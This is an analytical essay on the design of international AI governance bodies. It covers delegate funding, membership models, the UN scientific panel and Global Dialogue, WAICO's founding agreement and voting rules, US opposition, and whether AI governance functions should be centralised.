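Suppose a flight to Geneva costs $1,500 and a delegate needs $400 a day for five days. These figures are invented but realistic for many countries. Each delegate would then cost $3,500, and bringing two from each of the 30 missing countries would cost $210,000. Some of those governments may have stayed away by choice, so money would not necessarily have brought them all, but offering to pay would be a cheap way to find out which ones would come.

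The UN General Assembly encouraged governments, companies and foundations to offer travel support through voluntary contributions, but did not provide the money itself. A standing fund would be more reliable. The UN Human Rights Council has had one since 2012 for delegates from the least developed countries and small island states.

Staff time is a harder problem than travel costs. In the summer of 2026 an official responsible for AI could have gone to Washington for meetings in late June, to Geneva in early July and to Shanghai the week after. In Geneva the Dialogue overlapped with a UN forum on the information society and, on its second day, with the ITU's AI summit. Holding meetings together saves air fares, but a ministry with one AI specialist has to choose which to attend, while the United States can send a different expert to each.

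Small countries can share the work. A regional group could send one specialist on standards and another on human rights, and each could report to all the group's members. This saves time, but a member that disagrees with its neighbours may have nobody to speak for it.

### Does every country need to be a member?

The argument for universal membership has three premises: people should have a say in decisions that affect them, countries left out of an agreement will not keep it, and knowledge of local harm is scattered around the world.

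The first is a strong moral claim with practical consequences. The UN AI Advisory Body observed that subjects important to the excluded regions, such as access to computing power and the use of AI in war, were often missing from the agendas of the main initiatives. But a right to be heard does not imply an equal vote on every question. A government may also represent the people affected poorly. Giving a seat to a government that uses AI to watch its critics does not help those critics. Aneja and Gupta found that domestic surveillance was largely missing from the Dialogue, as one would expect when governments set the agenda.

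The second premise is only partly true. The Advisory Body argued that red lines for AI would be enforceable only with global support, but countries often follow rules they did not write if they need access to a market or a financial system. About 40 members set the Financial Action Task Force's rules against money laundering, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them. Membership also doesn't guarantee compliance. North Korea pursued a nuclear bomb while it was still in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The premise is most convincing when many countries could host a banned activity and would lose little by staying outside the agreement. That isn't true of frontier training today, but it may be once the cost falls far enough.

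The third premise has the best evidence, because models are often less safe in languages with little digital data. A speaker from Latin America and the Caribbean says in a United Nations transcript of the Dialogue that developers train and test on only a fraction of the world's 7,000 languages. But the premise supports wide participation more than universal membership, because the people who know about such failures are mostly nurses, teachers and local researchers, and few are diplomats. A small body could pay testers in fifty countries without admitting any of their governments. Admitting every government would not ensure that a body learns how a chatbot answers in Chichewa.

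Wide participation can still miss people who are offline, because an online consultation will not reach them. The civil society coalitions point out that these people are also largely absent from the data that developers use, and that this affects women disproportionately.

### The case for a small club

Because nearly all frontier training happens in two countries, a small club could make rules for it without waiting for everyone else, and would be less likely to leak secrets. Universal forums also struggle to agree on specifics. In *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026), Joris de Mooij argues that the inclusiveness that gives the UN its legitimacy also makes it difficult to get beyond the lowest common denominator. The co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue supports his argument. According to the UN Innovation Network, the summary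 has four areas of convergence: AI is promising if people weigh the risks, large divides persist, human rights and children need protection, and nobody can govern AI alone. Few governments would disagree with these points, and a developer could accept all four without changing what it does.

This argument depends on choosing members that can build frontier models, but the existing clubs choose them mainly for political closeness. The G7 and the safety institutes' network leave out China, and WAICO lacks the United States. Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories after its June summit, and China is not among them. A club chosen for the ability to build frontier models would include little more than the United States and China. Distrust between those two is the main obstacle to an agreement, and excluding other countries would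 not remove it.

Rival clubs could make the distrust worse. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise worried that Pax Silica and WAICO would together deepen the division of the world into two camps. Some countries are involved in both groups. Kazakhstan, for example, joined Pax Silica in June and signed WAICO's agreement three weeks later.

A club of AI-producing countries would also neglect some harms. The United States and China might well agree to keep models from helping terrorists make a virus, because both would suffer. They would have much less reason to restrict surveillance software that their own companies sell abroad.

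Smaller countries could act without the United States or China. In 1997 a coalition of small and medium-sized states and campaigners produced a treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and most countries joined, though the United States, Russia and China did not. A similar coalition could ban social scoring or certain kinds of surveillance on its members' territory, but it could not limit the AI models that companies train elsewhere, such as in California.

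### Starting small, or varying the membership

A club can also begin with a few members and grow. The most successful example is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Twenty-four countries signed it in 1987, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed out. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs, and changed the voting rules so that major decisions needed majorities among both developing and rich countries. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every UN member had joined.

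The Financial Action Task Force extended its obligations to nearly every country but kept most of the votes for its members. That can work, but countries on its lists have reason to resent rules they had little part in writing.

To follow the Montreal model, an AI club would need to offer latecomers something, such as access to chips, and let them reopen some early decisions. The UN AI Advisory Body doubted that being open to new members was enough. The OECD's principles and the G7 process were already open to other supporters, but the Advisory Body warned that such openness might not achieve representation as quickly as AI was spreading.

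Another approach is to vary the membership by function:

- All countries could take part in incident alerts, scientific assessment and general debate, where another member costs little and may know something useful.
- Regional groups could run tests in local languages and share computers. Aneja and Gupta want regional meetings that recur and have the money and authority to shape the Dialogue's priorities.
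- A small group could handle limits on frontier training and dangerous technical details. It would include the countries with frontier developers and those that host very large data centres.

Setting different membership rules for different functions fits the evidence better than one rule for everything, but it could leave most countries to debate while a few make the important decisions. The UN Security Council offers a partial remedy. The General Assembly elects ten of the Council's fifteen members, and the Council needs nine votes to act, so the five permanent members cannot pass anything without at least four of the elected ones. A small group on frontier AI could likewise reserve seats for countries elected by the rest, and set its voting threshold high enough that it could not act without some of their votes.

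## Mandates, and whether one body should hold them all

Reserved seats and voting thresholds are useful only if a body's mandate lets it decide something. A mandate has four parts: a subject, a set of powers, the addressees (the governments, companies or people over whom the body may use those powers) and a duration. Changing one part can transform a body. For example, if governments let the UN's scientific panel demand documents from companies, it would become close to an inspectorate, even with the same 40 members and subject.

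These are the main mandates that governments have agreed for AI since 2023:

| Body or treaty | Subject | Powers | Addressees | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Panel | Civilian AI | Assess existing research, without recommending policies | Governments, through the General Assembly | Three-year terms, with a review due in September 2027 |
| The Dialogue | Civilian AI | Discuss; the co-chairs write a summary | Governments and other participants | Yearly, with the same review |
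| WAICO | Civilian AI | Coordinate policies and standards, match buyers with suppliers | Member states | No fixed term; members can leave with a year's notice |
| Council of Europe convention | AI and human rights, except national defence | Set binding duties, review members' reports | States that ratify | No fixed term |

Neither WAICO's agreement nor the convention had taken effect by early November 2026.

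None of the four covers armed forces. In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly limited the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain but did not define that domain. The Assembly deals with military AI in separate resolutions. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, takes the exclusion as a sign that states prefer to discuss military AI in security forums.

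The line is hard to draw for general-purpose models, because a health ministry and an army can license the same one. The Panel can presumably assess what such a model can do, but not how the army uses it. If an army trained its own model and lost control of it, civilians in other countries might suffer just as much, and none of the four would have a mandate to ask what happened.

### What the Dialogue may decide

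The Dialogue has almost no power to make decisions. It meets once a year for one or two days, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside another UN conference. Governments gave it seven subjects, including safe systems, human rights, human oversight and open-source software. Two co-chairs choose the main topics and produce a summary, which is not binding.

The first session therefore made no decisions, but it did produce an 18-page summary, which co-chairs Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia published on 8 September 2026. Protecting children was a prominent recurring theme in it, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation. The Center's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the co-chairs as noting that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", so governments do not yet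 agree on what mandate a future body should have.

The second session will take place in New York on 3–4 May 2027, with South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis as co-chairs. The co-chairs must also consult governments and reach "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, when the General Assembly may also reconsider the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue.

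In a July 2025 draft of the resolution, the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, governments had considered a stronger approach, in which they would negotiate a declaration that companies and other organisations could also endorse. The final text replaced the negotiations with consultations and dropped the declaration, which also removed a way for developers to endorse a text that governments had agreed.

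The Panel has to present its annual report at the Dialogue, but the report is due the same month, so governments will probably have to start their consultations with the preliminary report, which will be ten months old by then.

### WAICO's founding agreement

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement a year later, and by November it had 38 founding members. China's legislature voted on 6 November to ratify the agreement (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). The foreign ministry spokesman quoted in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) said China was the first country to do so. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so it then needed two more.

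Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, has gone through the agreement article by article. It gives WAICO six functions:

- run a platform that matches supply and demand among its members;
- strengthen cooperation on capacity building;
- align AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
- encourage joint science and open-source development;
- promote global AI governance and convergence with the UN's work;
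- cooperate with other international organisations.

WAICO's Council of member states makes the decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the one used by the UN's Universal Postal Union, which has ten classes of contribution and a special one for the least developed countries. WAICO may also earn money from projects and accept donations, including from companies, if the Council approves and the money does not distort its purposes. Once enough members have ratified, this should give it a steadier income than the Panel gets from a few donors.

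The Council tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and the quorum is two-thirds of all members. In the extreme case, about 4/9 of the membership (two-thirds of two-thirds) can therefore decide for everyone:

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends and everyone votes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

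Magliveras gives the figure for 29 members as 13, but 13 out of 20 is only 65%. He also warns that a single vote would be enough if WAICO started with three members. That could happen only if one of the two members present abstained, since abstentions normally don't count as votes. His underlying worry is still sound, because three countries could adopt the financial regulations and rules of procedure before the other 35 had ratified.

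It is less clear what a decision could require members to do. Magliveras thinks WAICO might eventually adopt binding principles, while Chinese officials have been reassuring governments that it will demand little. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026) describes WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation that will not affect members' work with other partners or place "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development. That wording still allows necessary constraints, and nobody has explained who would decide which ones qualify.

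They also report WAICO's three priorities. It will put capacity building first, through training, joint research and better access to AI. It will match supply with demand and encourage industrial cooperation and open-source projects. It will also support the UN, including by carrying out the Global Digital Compact.

None of this involves checking anyone's behaviour. A contributor to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, had argued for a much stronger WAICO, with authority to monitor compliance as well as transfer technology. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) had said companies would have voting rights, but the signed agreement gives the votes to member states.

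### Supporters, critics and Kazakhstan

Supporters present WAICO as a way to correct an unequal system. CGTN pointed out that more than three-quarters of AI patents come from three economies, while many developing countries lack basic computing infrastructure. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, welcomes a stronger voice for the Global South and an offer of 5,000 training places for developing countries.

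The inequality is real, but WAICO may not be what addresses it. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) says that China plans to provide the training places through cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union and ASEAN. China could have done that without a new organisation. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová similarly describes WAICO as mostly a container for activities that already happen bilaterally.

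Other critics think WAICO has larger ambitions. In the same collection, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that training officials and setting standards gradually shape what people accept as best practice. He expects WAICO to make state control of information seem normal, and its members to promote that approach elsewhere. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, predicted before the signing that China would build agreement inside WAICO and then use it to coordinate positions at the UN.

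WAICO's 38 members would be a useful start for gathering votes, but they are only a fifth of the General Assembly. Basu notes that China already co-chairs a UN group on AI capacity building with 80 members, mostly countries. WAICO therefore helps less with gathering votes than its critics fear, though it does add a permanent staff and a budget.

WAICO membership also does not show that a government shares China's views. Kazakhstan has signed up to both WAICO and Pax Silica, and sent the same minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, to both ceremonies, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). In Washington he also signed a statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership", which favours "pro-innovation regulation". Elgeldina reports in *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*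 that his ministry saw WAICO as a forum for sharing expertise and expected no negative legal or economic consequences. The day after the signing in Shanghai, Kazakhstan's president offered to host WAICO's first session (Interfax-Kazakhstan, 2026). Kazakhstan is exploring its options with both groups, which is sensible for a small market.

China's offer could also become less attractive. Chatham House thinks WAICO would have little appeal without China's cheap, downloadable models, and cites reports that Chinese agencies have discussed whether to keep letting foreigners download the weights.

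### The American objection

In September 2025, the day before the UN launched the Dialogue, Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS reports that no other country pushed back. According to CSIS, the administration takes this position because it believes international rules would slow innovation, China has growing influence over the bodies that write them, and fears of existential risk are exaggerated. The administration would rather spread American standards by exporting American technology.

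This is a recent change. The first Trump administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found GPAI in 2020, and the Biden administration led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024.

Few governments go as far as the United States, and only Paraguay joined it in voting against the Panel's members. Britain supports the Panel, though, like the United States, it declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, complaining that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance. Many developing countries want the UN to do more, but they also insist on national sovereignty, which limits the powers they would give it.

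The Dialogue can't make rules, so the complaint about burdensome rules doesn't apply to it. A better argument is that its mandate could grow. Governments could widen it as early as September 2027, and international bodies are hard to abolish once they have staff and supporters. But a country that stays away has less influence over how the mandate grows. Staying away because of China also gives up influence. Basu reports that the United States left two international groups on digital rights and cyber skills at the start of 2026, and that organisations backed by China are moving into those areas.

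### One body or several

The standard analysis of whether to put AI governance under one roof is *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), in which Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp looked for lessons in the history of other international regimes. They weighed six considerations:

- In favour of a single body: it has more political power, and it is more efficient, which makes it easier for small states to take part.
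- Against: it may be slow and brittle, and it faces a choice between breadth and depth, because rules strict enough to matter drive members away.
- Depending on the design: a single body may prevent forum shopping, in which states take an issue to whichever institution suits them, and it may keep policies consistent.

Forum shopping can be damaging. In the 1980s the United States and other rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from WIPO, where developing countries had been resisting stricter rules, to the trade negotiations that created the World Trade Organization. There the rich countries won stricter rules, backed by trade sanctions. But forum shopping can also help, for instance when a coalition that is stuck in one forum makes progress in another. Cihon and his colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that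 locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation.

Breadth and depth matter most for a body that would combine soft and hard functions. Suppose that, of 190 countries, 90% would accept a scientific panel, 80% common standards and 30% inspections (invented figures). Three separate bodies would have 171, 152 and 57 members. A single body that required all three could have at most 57, and if countries made up their minds on each function independently it would have about

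190 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 41.

Combining functions in one body can also attract members. A country that wants technical help more than it dislikes inspections would refuse inspections on their own but accept the two together. The founding bargain of the International Atomic Energy Agency worked this way. Such a bargain would work less well for AI because the inspections would mainly concern the United States and China, which don't need the help.

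### Which functions belong together

Scientific assessment would benefit a lot from being in the same body as risk monitoring. Monitors who collect test results from developers would have the evidence that the Panel lacks, and scientists could tell them which results are meaningful. The two groups would need some separation, because monitors have to keep companies' secrets while scientists have to show their evidence. Publishing combined figures for the whole industry would meet both requirements.

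Incident reporting also fits well with monitoring, since each accident shows which warning signs people missed, but it fits badly with enforcement. American pilots have reported their own mistakes to NASA since 1976, under a scheme that the aviation regulator funds but does not run, because few would confess to the agency that can suspend their licences. An AI engineer would have the same worry about reporting a near miss to an enforcement body.

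It is less clear whether one body should both set standards and verify compliance. Inspectors quickly discover which clauses of a standard are ambiguous, so it helps if they work near the people who can rewrite those clauses. But an organisation that wrote a standard has some reason to defend it when inspections show that it doesn't work, so outsiders should review the results.

The worst mandates to combine are promoting a technology and policing it. From 1954 American law required the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. Critics accused it of being too easy on the industry, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the two jobs to different agencies. Japan's nuclear safety agency similarly belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The government created a separate regulator in 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident.

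The International Atomic Energy Agency also promotes nuclear technology and polices it, yet it has kept both tasks since 1957. The conflict is milder there because its safeguards inspectors look for material diverted to weapons, and catching a diversion doesn't show that reactors are a bad idea. But a safety regulator that shuts down a dangerous reactor damages the industry it is supposed to promote.

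An AI agency that lent older chips to poor countries and inspected frontier training runs would resemble the nuclear inspectorate, and its two tasks would rarely clash. An agency that distributed advanced models and also certified them as safe would resemble the Atomic Energy Commission, and its tasks would conflict. Belfield's proposed International AI Agency could be either kind, depending on which benefits it distributed.

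WAICO may face this problem sooner. Blablová cites studies finding that users can bypass the safeguards of some leading Chinese models more easily than those of comparable Western ones, and hopes that WAICO will encourage stricter testing. But if WAICO both supplied those models to its members and tested them, every bad result would reflect badly on its own service. It would do better to pay independent laboratories to run the tests and to publish all the results.

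### An office or a network

The UN AI Advisory Body proposed a small AI office in the UN Secretariat that would report to the Secretary-General and keep in touch with companies and civil society. The office would be a compromise, centralising the coordination but leaving the functions where they are. Because it would not regulate anyone, it would also avoid the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict between promoting nuclear power and regulating it.

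In resolution 79/325, governments relied on existing staff and a working group of UN agencies rather than creating such an office. The UN's digital office now does part of the job, but it has little authority over the rest of the system. The World Health Organization, UNESCO and the ITU each have their own member governments and budgets, and the Secretary-General can't give them orders. A coordinator could tell two agencies that they were building the same database but couldn't make either stop.

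The alternative is to accept a network of overlapping institutions, which Klein and Patrick thought likely in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In *Moving beyond competition* (2026), Turobov, Coyle and Harding argue for cooperation in one domain at a time instead of a single comprehensive framework. A network keeps working if one body fails, and it suits present politics. The United States can test models with other safety institutes while it rejects UN governance, China can build WAICO, and both can work on standards at ISO.

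Networks handle tasks badly when no member is responsible for them. The cryptography discoveries of 2026 were such a case, because no international body had a mandate to receive a warning about them. A small AI office could fill part of this gap by publishing a list of which body handles which function, accepting notices that fall outside every body's mandate, and forwarding each one within a day to a body that can act on it. The office would need a duty officer and a contact in every agency, but no power over any government.
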